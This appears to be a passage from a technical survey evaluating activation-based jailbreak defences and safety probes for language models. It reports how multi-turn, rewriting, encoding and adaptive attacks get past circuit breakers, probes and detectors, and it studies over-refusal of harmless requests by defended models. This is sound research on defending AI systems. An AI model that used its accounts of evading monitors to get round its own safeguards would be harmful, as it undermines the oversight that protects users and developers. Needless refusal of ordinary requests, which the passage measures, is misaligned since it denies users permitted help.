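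The outside tester also tried 200 WildChat prompts and got refusal rates similar to the original ones: 5.5% for Llama without circuit breakers, 9% with them, and 20% for Claude 3 Opus. Claude refused about twice as many prompts as the altered Llama on WildChat, but about a quarter as many on OR-Bench. Many WildChat refusals had nothing to do with danger. For instance, Claude declined to write stories about copyrighted characters, and some replies counted as refusals only asked for clarification. WildChat is useful for estimating how often ordinary users will be refused, but it contains few hard negatives that reveal an oversensitive defence.

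XSTest would not have been a good substitute here. Its safe prompts sound alarming, but they were in the retain set, so the model had trained on them.

Some researchers have defended circuit breakers against the OR-Bench result by arguing that many of the benchmark's prompts contain odd, suspicious phrases, and that a developer might not mind if a model refused them. They also note that the altered model refuses harmful requests that contain no alarming words, so it can't be relying on vocabulary alone. But some of its mistakes would be hard to accept in a product. For example, it refused to help a user who had Covid and could barely breathe, apparently because the user asked for treatment "without breaking the law".

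These refusals also make the reduction in attack success harder to interpret, because a model can become more robust either by distinguishing harmful requests better or by refusing more of everything that looks suspicious. Since an altered model has no threshold to adjust, one solution would be to train several versions at different strengths and compare their attack success at equal refusal rates on hard negatives.

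### Later tests with other attacks

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reached 100% attack success against both circuit-breaker models and against three models without the defence. They used a white-box threat model, which they call unrealistic for closed models.

Xu and colleagues provide a broader test with text attacks alone. They applied 13 attacks to Mistral and Llama 3 with and without each of five defences. Their defence success rate is the relative reduction in attack success:

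ν = (α − α_d) / α

Here α is the attack success rate without the defence and α_d is the rate with it. The table gives eight of the results for circuit breakers on Llama 3. The last column is estimated from ν and the undefended rates that Xu and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper. Its values are approximate because a few of their percentages are slightly inconsistent with those rates.

| Attack | Type of disguise | Success without defence | Relative reduction | Success with circuit breakers |
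|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActorBreaker | Escalation over turns | 68.0% | 24.3% | about 51% |
| CodeAttacker | Framing as another task | 57.5% | 28.7% | about 41% |
| ReNeLLM | Rewording and framing as another task | 66.0% | 60.6% | about 26% |
| Multijail | Translation | 47.0% | 78.1% | about 10% |
| PAIR | Rewriting by a language model | 37.0% | 76.4% | about 9% |
| PAP | Persuasive rewording | 39.0% | 96.2% | about 2% |
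| DrAttack | Splitting | 15.5% | 96.8% | about 1% |
| CipherChat | Encoding | 20.5% | 100.0% | 0% |

Circuit breakers cut the average success rate of all 13 attacks on Llama 3 from 41.6% to about 12%. This reduction of roughly 70%, compared with 90% in the original evaluation, varied widely between attacks. Circuit breakers stopped nearly all the split and persuasive requests, but only about a quarter of the CodeAttacker and ActorBreaker attacks that had previously worked.

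The results also depend on the model. Circuit breakers blocked all the encoded attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on Llama 3, but only 60% of those on Mistral. They reduced successful split-request attacks by 97% on Llama 3 and 23% on Mistral.

Xu and colleagues also tested Hidden State Guard, which reads activations to block prompts before the model answers. It blocked nearly all attempts for most types of attack, and they conclude that filters of this kind give the most reliable protection. It was weakest against escalating conversations and translated requests. It reduced the success of translated requests by 20% on Mistral and 49% on Llama 3, while circuit breakers, which fail on somewhat different attacks, reduced it by 86% and 78%.

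This ranking doesn't account for how often Hidden State Guard would block a harmless story, translation or coding request, because Xu and colleagues checked the defences' side effects on maths and logic tasks. The guard caused little or no loss of accuracy on those tasks. Circuit breakers reduced accuracy slightly but added almost no computation.

### Multi-turn conversations

Zou and colleagues limit their claim to single-turn conversations, the kind of data they trained on. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) tested the same Llama 3 circuit-breaker model with Crescendo, an attack that starts with harmless messages and escalates over several turns.

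One test of circuit breakers used ten harmful goals that a Llama 3 model with the defence refused when asked directly. An attacking model made 20 attempts at each goal, with up to ten turns per conversation, and could go back and try again. Another language model judged 54.2% of these attempts successful. The rate for ordinary Llama 3 was only slightly higher, so circuit breakers gave little protection against these attacks.

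Bullwinkel and colleagues contrast this figure with the 3.8% average in the original evaluation. The two tests differ in their requests, graders, number of tries and number of turns, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of conversation alone. They also found that their automated scorer's results sometimes didn't match their definition of success, so they carried out five attacks by hand and confirmed that all five worked. Their findings and Xu and colleagues' result for ActorBreaker are together good evidence of a real weakness, although its exact size is uncertain.

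They then used the five conversations to find out why the defence failed. They kept each harmful answer the same, changed the text before it and compared the answer's activations. The activations were close to those of the harmful training set when the answer followed a direct request, but mostly overlapped with those of the retain set when it followed the full conversation.

A small neural network trained to tell the two sets apart gave a similar result. It was 99.9% accurate on unseen single-turn examples, but it generally classified fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful as the researchers restored more of the conversation. The largest drop usually came from adding one earlier turn.

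This classifier may have learned to tell its two source datasets apart rather than to recognise harm, but circuit breakers were trained on the same two datasets. If a conversation makes a harmful answer look like retain-set material, the rerouting probably won't take effect, whatever the classifier has learned.

This finding undermines the argument that harmful answers have the same representation under every attack. In these conversations, identical words had different activations depending on what came before them. Putting the whole conversation into one message gave nearly the same activations and usually still produced a harmful answer, so the separate turns were not essential. A defender may therefore need training examples with misleading context, including examples within a single message.

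Husieva and Alvarez point out that this explanation is based on five handmade conversations, one attack method and one model family. Their own results may seem to conflict with it, since harmful conversations became easier to distinguish from benign ones as the number of turns increased.

The difference probably comes from what each team measured. Bullwinkel and colleagues used the tokens of the answer and compared them with single-turn training data. Husieva and Alvarez used the end of the user's message, and their best harmfulness direction came from multi-turn conversations, while one learned from single requests was less reliable. Harm can therefore be detectable in the activations even if a defence trained on single-turn data misses it.

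Husieva and Alvarez also compared the harmfulness directions with directions that separate successful attacks from failed ones, which they used as a rough measure of refusal. The two sets of directions were only weakly aligned, so a model could represent a conversation as harmful and still comply. Husieva and Alvarez didn't test any defences, including circuit breakers. A separate experiment is needed to test whether multi-turn examples in the harmful set would close the gap. It should leave at least one attack method out of training because the directions differed between methods.

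### Latent adversarial training

Circuit breakers do not simulate an attacker during training. Latent adversarial training does, by disturbing the model's hidden activations and training it to behave safely despite the disturbance. In its basic form, the objective is

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(h + δ; θ) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, h is an activation, δ is the disturbance, and L measures how unsafe or otherwise wrong the resulting output is. E averages over the training examples. The inner step finds the most damaging disturbance no larger than ε, and the outer step changes the model so that this disturbance does less damage.

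The method appeals to defenders because a single disturbance in activation space might stand in for many differently worded attacks. But even perfect training guarantees protection only against disturbances up to size ε at the chosen layers. A disguised prompt might change the activations by more than ε or in other layers. A test therefore needs new text attacks as well as disturbances like those used in training.

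R2D2 shows how misleading a test on familiar attacks can be, although it was trained on text rather than disturbed activations. GCG succeeded against it 7.8% of the time, and PAIR 59.9%. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) attributes this gap to R2D2 having learned to resist attacks that push the model towards a fixed opening phrase, which PAIR depends on much less.

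### The Activation Boundary Defense

The Activation Boundary Defense constrains a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. Gao, Geng and colleagues designed it after analysing Vicuna-7B's activations on more than 30,000 benign, harmful and jailbreak prompts (*Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, 2025). The activations for plain harmful requests formed a cluster, and those for successful jailbreaks lay mostly outside it. The researchers concluded that a model detects harm within this region and becomes less sensitive to it outside.

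The defence pulls extreme values back towards the centre. It replaces each number x in an activation vector with

x′ = α · tanh( β(x − μ) ) + μ

Here μ is the average value in that layer, α limits how far x′ can be from μ, and β controls how sharply the limit takes effect. The function tanh leaves small numbers almost unchanged and brings large ones close to 1 or −1. With μ = 0, α = 2 and β = 0.5, a value of 0.2 stays at about 0.2, while a value of 6 becomes about 1.99.

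An automated search chooses the layers and settings. It scores configurations higher if they stop more attacks and affect fewer layers, with 80% of the weight on stopping attacks. Gao and colleagues ran the search on 400 AdvBench requests with one version of GCG, then tested the defence on 50 others. The table shows the share of requests for which the model did not give a harmful answer.

| Attack | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-7B, defended | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B, defended |
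|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GCG | 4% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| AutoDAN | 6% | 44% | 98% | 100% |
| PAIR | 30% | 76% | 72% | 92% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 10% | 58% | 74% | 100% |

Gao and colleagues report an average defence success rate of over 98%. The results in the table average 98.4% for Llama 2 but only 75.6% for Vicuna. On Vicuna, the defence stopped every GCG attack, the kind used in the search, but was much weaker against the other three kinds of attack. They attribute this to Vicuna's limited safety training, which gives the defence a less clear boundary.

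"Defence success rate" also means something different here than in Xu and colleagues' study. Gao and colleagues count all requests that don't produce a harmful answer, including those the model would have refused without the defence. For PAIR on Llama 2, their rate rises from 72% to 92%, so attack success falls from 28% to 8%. Xu and colleagues would report that fall as a defence success rate of 71%.

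The Vicuna results also raise doubts about the proposed mechanism, because moving an activation into the region where plain harmful requests lie evidently doesn't ensure a refusal. With the defence on, all the jailbreak activations that Gao and colleagues measured fell within that region, up from less than 40%, yet 56% of AutoDAN attacks still succeeded.

The defence had almost no effect on speed or answer quality. On Vicuna, the average quality score rose from 3.28 to 3.33 out of 5. SafeDecoding, which changes the model's output probabilities, scored 3.25 and stopped more AutoDAN, PAIR and DeepInception attacks on that model. The quality test used general instructions, so it doesn't measure how often the model refuses harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. Gao and colleagues tested only single-turn attacks and suggest adjusting the limits from turn to turn in longer conversations.

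### Garbled answers and disagreeing graders

An altered model can begin a harmful answer and then lapse into nonsense, so a grader has to decide whether the readable part contains anything useful. Automated graders may judge this badly because they learned mostly from the output of ordinary models. Beyer and colleagues cite earlier evidence that graders produce more false positives on circuit-breaker models than on comparable models. Some later tests that lacked manual checks may therefore have overstated how often attacks succeed against circuit-breaker models.

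Nonsense also complicates the over-refusal test, because a search for refusal phrases such as "I can't help with that" would miss a garbled reply to a harmless request. Zou and colleagues therefore also measured perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly. This catches nonsense, but any cut-off between unusual writing and a broken answer is a matter of judgement.

Grading errors matter most when a defence works well. If a is the true attack success rate, R_g is the share of harmful answers that the grader recognises and F_g is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly counts as harmful, then

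measured success rate = R_g · a + F_g · (1 − a)

If the grader recognises every harmful answer but wrongly counts 5% of the others as harmful, the error depends on the true success rate. A true rate of 40% appears as 43%, which hardly matters, but a true rate of 2% appears as 6.9%, more than three times the correct figure.

Beyer and colleagues measured how much graders disagree by scoring about 5.3 million answers with two widely used graders, from HarmBench and StrongREJECT. The measured success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models. Since the bias varies between models, using the same grader for two defences doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

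Beyer and colleagues recommend using several graders and checking around 100 answers by hand for each new attack or defence. This should reveal a serious problem but won't settle small differences. Even if a person finds no grading errors in 100 harmless answers, the false positive rate could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence. That is nearly as large as the 3.8% average that Zou and colleagues report for Llama 3, although they also checked the grader's judgements by hand.

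### One attempt or many

Many evaluations use greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most likely next token, and grade one answer per prompt. Real chatbots usually choose tokens with some randomness, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed later. If each attempt has an independent chance q of success, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − q)^N

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 18% over 20 attempts and 63% over 100. A model that looks nearly perfect in a single-attempt test may therefore offer much less protection against someone who keeps trying.

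The same formula applies to a grader's false positives. PAIR can generate up to 60 answers for each request. If the model never gave a harmful answer but each answer had an independent 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, PAIR would appear to succeed on 45% of requests. Beyer and colleagues therefore want researchers to report single-attempt and many-attempt results separately, and to check apparent successes by hand when an attack makes many attempts.

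To measure how much results vary between attempts, Xu and colleagues generated ten attack prompts for each of 12 questions and calculated the standard deviation of each question's outcomes. For a success rate p, this is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0 if all ten attempts have the same outcome and 0.5 if half succeed. The average was 0.03 for the most stable attack, 0.31 for PAIR and 0.44 for ReNeLLM. On several questions ReNeLLM scored 0.49, which corresponds to four or six successes in ten, so a single attempt was almost as likely to fail as to succeed. A score of 0 doesn't necessarily mean an attack is effective, because ten failures also give 0.

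### Small test sets and inconsistent set-ups

Most public jailbreak datasets have between 100 and 500 harmful prompts, and researchers often use only some of them. Beyer and colleagues found evaluations with as few as 40 prompts. If 75 attacks out of 150 succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. This interval accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of prompts, not for grading errors or random variation in the answers.

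The Activation Boundary Defense test used 50 prompts, so each answer changes the result by two percentage points. A score of 50 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of about 93%, and the 44% result against AutoDAN could reflect a true rate from 30% to 59%. The multi-turn test of circuit breakers included about 200 attempts, but they are not independent because they cover only ten goals.

Over-refusal figures have the same problem. Mistral's rise from 2.0% to 3.4% on WildChat amounts to seven extra refusals in 500 requests.

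Small technical choices can also change a result. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama-3.1-8B with several reasonable settings for the chat template, token filter and numerical precision, and attack success ranged from 71% to 85%. Such differences may help explain why PAIR succeeded against Mistral with circuit breakers 23.3% of the time in the original evaluation, but about 42% of the time in Xu and colleagues' test.

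Larger tests take a lot of computation, however, because GCG with its default settings runs the model 256,000 times for each harmful prompt. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that a small test can be enough when an effect is large, and some of the effects here are. Chance in the choice of prompts can't explain a fall from 84.9% to 3.3% under prefilling, or a rise in refusals from 4% to 38.5%. But if 5 of 100 attacks succeed against one defence and 10 of 100 against another, the test is too small to show which is better.

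## What happens when the attacker knows the defence?

Attackers who can adapt to a defence usually beat it much more often than a fixed set of attacks does. In published tests, defences that stopped nearly every attack in a fixed set let through a quarter, half or almost all of the attacks developed against them. Probes have the same weakness, although some designs have resisted adaptive attacks better than others so far.

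### Why a static attack set gives only a lower bound

Suppose A is the set of all attacks that a particular attacker could carry out, S is the smaller set that a tester tries, and s(a) is the success rate of attack a. Then

max over S of s(a) ≤ max over A of s(a)

because trying more attacks can't lower the best result. A low success rate on S shows that those attacks fail, but someone may still find a better one. An attacker can also use a different attack for each request. If two attacks each get answers to 30 of 100 requests, and the two groups don't overlap, the attacker can get 60 answers. A paper that averages over attacks would report 30%.

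A static test gives at best a lower bound on the attack success rate, because grading errors can push the measured rate above the true one. The bound also applies only to attackers with the same access as the tester. If an attack needs the model's parameters, its success rate is weak evidence of what an ordinary chatbot user can do.

Adaptive tests also give only a lower bound on how often an attacker can succeed, but it is usually much higher than the bound from fixed attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, adapting their methods to each. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Against one model fine-tuned to ignore instructions planted in the data it processes, a benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and adaptive attacks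 96%. Apart from circuit breakers, which failed completely, the defences appear to work on text rather than activations, so these results are only indirect evidence about probes.

An attacker doesn't always need to know the defence in detail. MELON runs an AI agent twice to check for planted instructions. An automated search succeeded against it 76% of the time without being told how it works and 95% of the time with full knowledge, so most of the attack's success came from being able to try repeatedly.

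Automated adaptive attacks can still miss weaknesses. On a selected set of defences and scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human participants in a competition collectively succeeded every time. Nasr and colleagues conclude that an evaluation can't prove a defence robust, even if every attack in it fails. They also deliberately gave their attacks a large computing budget, so their results don't show how much computation is needed to break each defence.

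### Static tests can rank defences wrongly

A static test would still be useful for choosing between defences if it ranked them correctly, but it doesn't always do so. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, compared two ways of training a model to treat a disguised request like the plain version. One trains the model to give the same answer to both. The other, activation consistency training, makes the activations match:

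L = Σ ‖ h_new(disguised) − h_original(plain) ‖²

The sum covers every layer and the few tokens both prompts share, which are the end of the chat template and the start of the reply. h_original comes from a frozen copy of the model, and h_new comes from the copy being trained.

The researchers tested both methods on five reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. On GPT-OSS-20B, they used the methods to defend against prompt injection. Fixed attacks from one benchmark succeeded 4.4% of the time against the answer-trained model and 29.6% against the activation-trained one. When an attacker was trained against each model, the answer-trained model did worse, with attacks succeeding 57.4% of the time compared with 37.0% for the activation-trained one. The test with the trained attacker used a different benchmark, which may account for some of the change. On Gemma-4-E4B-it,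 both methods cut the success of fixed attacks to nearly zero, but neither held up against the trained attacker.

Activation consistency training did better against jailbreaks. The trained attacker succeeded almost every time against the undefended models, but after this training its success rate fell to nearly zero on three of the five. This is encouraging evidence for a defence that alters activations, although it comes from one kind of automated attacker. The main check for side effects in the jailbreak experiments was a multiple-choice exam, which can't show whether the model now refuses harmless requests that are framed like jailbreaks.

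### Probes and detectors under adaptive attack

In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (ICLR 2026), Bailey, Serrano and colleagues found that attacks could cut the recall of harmfulness probes from 100% to 0% while still jailbreaking the model 90% of the time. Some probe designs were more robust than others.

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* reports a similar collapse for HiddenDetect, which measures how closely a prompt's activations align with a refusal direction. The researchers gave the attacker full access to the model and the detector, and set the detector's threshold for a 5% false positive rate. They combined the attack success rate with recall:

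evasion success rate = attack success rate × (1 − recall)

On Vicuna-7B, 90% of attacks obtained a harmful answer and HiddenDetect caught almost none of them, so the evasion success rate was also 90%. On Llama-2-7B, 81% of attacks obtained a harmful answer and the evasion success rate was 78%, which implies that HiddenDetect caught about 4% of the successful attacks.

The product is exact only if the detector is equally likely to catch successful and unsuccessful attacks. If it mostly catches prompts the model would have refused anyway, the true evasion rate is higher.

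The same paper proposes a detector that tracks how a prompt's nearest benign neighbours change from layer to layer. It kept a recall of 85% on Vicuna-7B under an adaptive attack. The detector's designers reported that result, and an independent attacker might evade it more often.

Mitra's probe on the opening tokens of a reply, described in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, also had mixed results. On Llama, it caught every attack in two adaptive variants. In a variant designed to lower the probe's score, it caught only 65%, and 30% of the attacks succeeded. On Mistral, the probe caught none of the adaptive attacks. In another variant, the Llama probe stopped every harmful reply, but the benign control revealed that it also stopped every harmless reply with the same kind of opening.

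*BASIS* (2026) uses one probe to detect prompt injections and another to predict whether they will succeed. With the defence on, 0.6% of attacks in a static mixture succeeded. The researchers then ran two attack methods against each probe. Three of the four combinations never succeeded, but the fourth succeeded 24.0% of the time and cut the recall of the success-predicting probe from 94.0% to 73.3%. An attacker would use the combination that works, so its 24.0% success rate matters more than the 6% average over all four. With only 50 prompts per combination, the true rate could be between about 14% and 37%.

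### Seven safeguards around one model

Developers often combine several safeguards, hoping that one will catch what another misses. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, published in August 2026, Alotaibi and Ahmed tested this with seven safeguards and the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. Their main target was Vicuna-7B, an older open model with weak safety training, because studying how defences fail requires a model on which attacks often succeed. They repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7B, which refuses much more readily.

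The tests used two automated attackers with information about which safeguard was in place. The "search" attacker tried many combinations of framing sentences, while the "rewriting" attacker was a language model that revised its own prompts. The table gives results for Vicuna-7B, with each safeguard used alone. Attack success is calculated over 300 attempts, from three independent runs on the 100 requests. False refusals are the share of JailbreakBench's 100 benign prompts refused by either the safeguard or the model itself.

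| Safeguard | Plain harmful requests blocked | Search attacker's success | Rewriting attacker's success | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Guard model | 98% | 3% | 19% | 26% |
| Majority vote over altered copies of the prompt | – | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Mid-layer probe | 89% | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Early-layer probe | 21% | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Filter for improbable text | 0% | 72% | 24% | 8% |
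| Filter for unusual tokens | 0% | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| System prompt that encourages refusal | – | 75% | 7% | 39% |

The mid-layer probe performed well on plain requests, with an AUROC of 0.933, and blocked 89 of the 100 harmful ones. But it blocked none of the search attacker's 300 final prompts, and attack success was almost the same as with no safeguard. On average, attacked prompts scored 66.4 points lower than the plain versions of the same requests. The highest-scoring attacked prompt reached −10.5, well below the threshold of −5.2.

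The search could only return prompts that the probe had passed, so the zero detection rate is not very surprising. It is more informative that the search found such a prompt every time and that 73% of these prompts led to harmful answers.

A lower threshold would have blocked even more benign prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed had set it to block about 1% of 805 general instructions, but at that setting the probe already blocked 26% of JailbreakBench's benign prompts, which are hard negatives written as counterparts to the harmful requests.

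How well a defence appears to work also depends on the attacker. The guard model let through 3% of the search attacker's attempts and 19% of the rewriting attacker's, even though the rewriting attacker tried about a thirtieth as many candidate prompts for each request. Testing with only the search attacker would have overstated the guard model's protection and missed the benefit of the system prompt, which made no difference to the search attacker's success rate but cut the rewriting attacker's from 22% to 7%.

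### Three meanings of "failing together"

If two safeguards fail independently, the chance that both miss an attack is the product of their individual miss rates. In general, for safeguards that see the same prompt, the probability that both fail is

P = p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

where p₁ and p₂ are the individual failure rates and ρ is the correlation between the failures. If each safeguard fails 10% of the time, two independent ones fail together 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, they fail together 5.5% of the time, so the second safeguard removes a little under half of the remaining attacks instead of nine-tenths.

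Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that an experiment could measure three different quantities, or estimands, that are easy to confuse:

- Behaviour-level co-vulnerability: whether the same harmful requests get past both safeguards when the attacker writes a separate prompt for each one.
- Prompt-level co-failure: whether one prompt gets past both safeguards. The formula above applies to this quantity.
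- Assembled-stack residual: how often an attacker succeeds against the complete system.

Two safeguards can have high behaviour-level co-vulnerability but low prompt-level co-failure. For example, an attacker might get the same forbidden answer past a text filter with one prompt and past a probe with another, even though each safeguard would have caught the prompt that got past the other. Only attacks on the complete system can show whether a single prompt could get past every safeguard.

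### How much repeated attacks agree without any defence

To interpret a correlation between two safeguards, a tester needs to know how much agreement to expect from the attacks themselves. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore ran the search attacker repeatedly against Vicuna with no safeguard, recorded which requests succeeded in each run, and calculated the correlation between runs. The average was 0.620, with the three pairs of runs ranging from 0.564 to 0.658. The correlation between two safeguards must exceed this level, called the null correlation, before it suggests a shared weakness.

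No pair of safeguards had a correlation clearly above the null. Excluding the guard model, correlations between safeguards attacked separately ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. The two probes had the highest correlation, but it was only 0.026 above the null, and the 95% interval for a pair was typically 0.343 wide.

The safeguards tend to fail on the same requests, and the main reason seems to be that some requests are easier to get answered than others. The average correlation between their failures fell from 0.585 to 0.171 after adjusting for how often each request succeeded without a defence. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that the failures are correlated because the safeguards work in similar ways.

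The prompt-level results also need a control. When the researchers ran 800 final attack prompts through every safeguard, the results for the early-layer probe and the filter for improbable text had a correlation of 1.000 because both let every prompt through. Adding the undefended model to the comparison makes this obvious, since its results are identical.

Grading errors probably don't change these conclusions. The automated grader gave no verdict on 240 of 8,003 answers, mostly from successful attacks, and counting those as failures would have lowered attack success by seven to nine percentage points, depending on the safeguard. A second grader judged those answers. One of the researchers labelled 618 answers, mostly difficult ones, without seeing the grader's verdicts. Using those labels changed the null correlation to 0.594, and no pair that excluded the guard model had a higher correlation.

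### What the complete stack does

With all seven safeguards in place, the search attacker succeeded 2.3% of the time, compared with 3.0% for the guard model alone. That difference is too small to be meaningful, so the researchers also tested the other six safeguards without the guard model. Attacks succeeded 57.3% of the time against the six together and 64.7% of the time against the best of them on its own.

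Someone who had tested each safeguard separately would have expected a better result, because only 47.3% of requests succeeded against all six in those tests. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute such gaps to interactions between safeguards, but chance in the attacks can also produce them. Under the null correlation, two runs against an undefended model that each succeed on 74% of requests would both succeed on only about 67%. The prediction for the two probes, which blocked nothing under attack, was also about 67%. When the researchers attacked the probes together, 75% of requests succeeded, roughly the same as with no defence. This prediction was too low because it required the attacker to succeed in two separate runs.

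Random variation in the attacks can't explain the false refusals, since nobody optimised the benign prompts. Tested one at a time, the seven safeguards refused 60 of the 100 benign prompts between them. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had refused. The refusal-encouraging system prompt and the vote over altered copies both change how the model generates its answer, and together they evidently caused refusals that neither caused alone.

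If the safeguards had refused independently, the expected refusal rate would have been 81%, apparently close to the measured rate. This estimate is somewhat inflated because it counts the model's own 8% refusal rate once for every layer. On OR-Bench, the complete stack refused 398 of 400 harmless prompts.

The extra layers did much more harm than good on this model. Adding six safeguards to the guard model reduced attack success by a few percentage points at most, but raised false refusals from 26% to 83%.

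### What carries over to frontier models

The specific numbers probably don't carry over to other settings. Alotaibi and Ahmed say their study doesn't establish the same pattern at frontier scale, in proprietary systems or in multi-turn conversations. Their probes are linear and take the prompt as input, whereas Anthropic's production probe uses every layer and scores the reply as it is generated. Their attackers could also check candidate prompts against the probe as often as their budget allowed, while a company can limit attempts and ban accounts. Paid red-teamers, who had no such access to the probe in Anthropic's system, found only one high-risk vulnerability in that system.

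The need to retest probes on each model applies beyond these experiments. The text filters and guard model blocked the same share of plain requests on Vicuna and Llama 2 because they didn't use the target model. The mid-layer probe blocked none of the search attacker's prompts on Vicuna but 49% on Llama 2.

Even that improvement was mostly illusory. In the run that Alotaibi and Ahmed examined in detail, the probe blocked 48 prompts, but only one of those requests had succeeded against Llama 2 without a safeguard. A company that reports how many attacks its classifier blocks should therefore also report how many of them would have worked without it.

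Strong defences also make correlated failure harder to measure. The search attacker succeeded on only about 15% of requests against undefended Llama 2, and estimates of the null correlation varied from 0.171 to 0.504. The full stack stopped all 300 attempts, but it also refused every benign prompt. On a frontier system where attacks rarely succeed, a tester would need far more attempts to tell whether two safeguards share a weakness.

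Anthropic found that its probe adds information to a text classifier, but it tested this on recorded attacks. The result therefore covers only how the two fail on a fixed set of prompts. An attacker who works against both at once could still find prompts that neither detects.

### JBShield and two different adaptive tests

*JBShield* (2025) shows that calling a test "adaptive" doesn't guarantee that it is a strong one. The detector calculates two scores from the activation of a prompt's last token. One measures a "toxic" concept and the other a "jailbreak" concept, each at its own layer. It flags a prompt only if both scores reach their thresholds:

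flag if s_toxic ≥ T_toxic and s_jailbreak ≥ T_jailbreak

Flagging a prompt only when both its toxicity score and its jailbreak score are high should reduce false alarms, since a prompt that scores high on just one is allowed through. But an attacker then has to lower only one score to avoid detection.

The JBShield researchers tested adaptive attacks by adapting three attack methods to the detector and generating 50 jailbreak prompts for each model. They reported exceptional robustness, including a 0% success rate for GCG-based attacks on Llama-3-8B. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) also found that standard GCG didn't produce prompts that evaded the detector. They then designed a different adaptive attack that succeeded up to 53.4% of the time in their main tests. They note that the original paper doesn't describe its adaptive attack in enough detail to reproduce it.

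The 53.4% success rate counts only the 88 requests for which the attack produced a candidate prompt. The attack succeeded on 47 of them, or 47% of all 100 requests. The average over five settings was 46.2% by Derya and Sunar's measure, or about 43% of all requests. When they recalibrated JBShield with 10 to 50 examples, the rate ranged from 43.6% to 64.1%, so the weakness wasn't specific to one calibration.

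JBShield also has a component that alters the activations of suspicious prompts to make a safe answer more likely. This cut attack success from 53.4% to 30.7% in the strongest of the main settings, still far above the original 0%.

### The replacement detector

Derya and Sunar's replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), uses several layers and token positions. For each layer l, it subtracts the average activation of harmless prompts from that of plainly harmful ones to get a refusal direction r_l. It then measures how closely a new prompt's activation aligns with that direction at token position p:

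f(l, p) = cos( r_l, h(l, p) )

RTV does this at three layers for the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers. It compares this "fingerprint" with those of 100 harmless and 100 plainly harmful prompts, using the Mahalanobis distance:

d(f) = √( (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ) )

μ is the average fingerprint of a group, and Σ is the group's covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The distance measures how unusual a fingerprint is for the group. If a fingerprint had only two unrelated numbers, one three standard deviations from its average and the other four, the distance would be √(3² + 4²) = 5. When numbers normally rise and fall together, a prompt that breaks the pattern gets a larger distance.

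RTV calculates a prompt's distance to each group and uses the smaller distance. It flags prompts that are far from both groups, so it is designed to pass plain harmful requests and leave them to the model's refusal training. It needs no jailbreak examples, whereas JBShield needs about 30 for each attack family.

RTV had an AUROC of 0.99 on the 164 prompts that had defeated JBShield. It detected all of them at a threshold intended to give 5% false positives, and 81.1% at a threshold intended to give 1%. This comparison favours RTV, because the attacker had developed the prompts against JBShield and had not adapted them to RTV.

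Derya and Sunar also tested nine other attack types, with 50 prompts each. RTV caught every prompt in five of them, including encoded, translated and split requests. It caught 96% of a sixth type and 88% of standard GCG prompts. It did much worse on AutoDAN (72%) and PAIR (58%), which produce more natural text. JBShield caught 97% of AutoDAN prompts and 77% of PAIR prompts, although it had the advantage of examples from each attack family.

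The perfect results may partly reflect how strange the attack prompts look. The benign test prompts were everyday instructions from Alpaca, with none of the disguises used in the attacks, and RTV flagged 7% of them.

### RTV's own adaptive test

Only RTV's developers, Derya and Sunar, have tested it against an adaptive attacker. They built two attacks with full knowledge of the model, fingerprint and threshold. The better one succeeded on 7 of 100 requests and took about 13 times as many steps on average as their attack on JBShield. They argue that the attacker faces a conflict, because changing the activations enough to prevent a refusal also makes the fingerprint look less like that of a harmless prompt.

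This is much better than JBShield's result, but it is still only a lower bound on how often an attacker could succeed. With 100 requests, the true success rate of that attack could be from about 3% to 14%. The test covers one model and one form of attack, and the attacker had to stop after 600 steps. Most attempts used much of that budget, so a larger one might help the attacker. However, the successful attempts finished relatively early, which suggests that extra steps alone would not make most of the remaining attempts succeed.

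Existing attacks may already be a bigger problem than the adaptive one. RTV missed 42% of the PAIR prompts, even though PAIR isn't designed to evade it. The paper doesn't report how many of those prompts led to harmful answers, so the 42% can't be compared directly with the 7%. A full test would run PAIR and similar attacks against the model and RTV together, and let the attacks adapt to both.

Derya and Sunar also did not test RTV against an attacker with direct access to the model's input vectors. Their attackers could only change the prompt's text. They say such access is needed for the kind of attack Bailey and colleagues used to bypass Mahalanobis detectors on raw activations, so it is still unknown whether RTV would withstand it. RTV's smaller set of features might make evasion harder.
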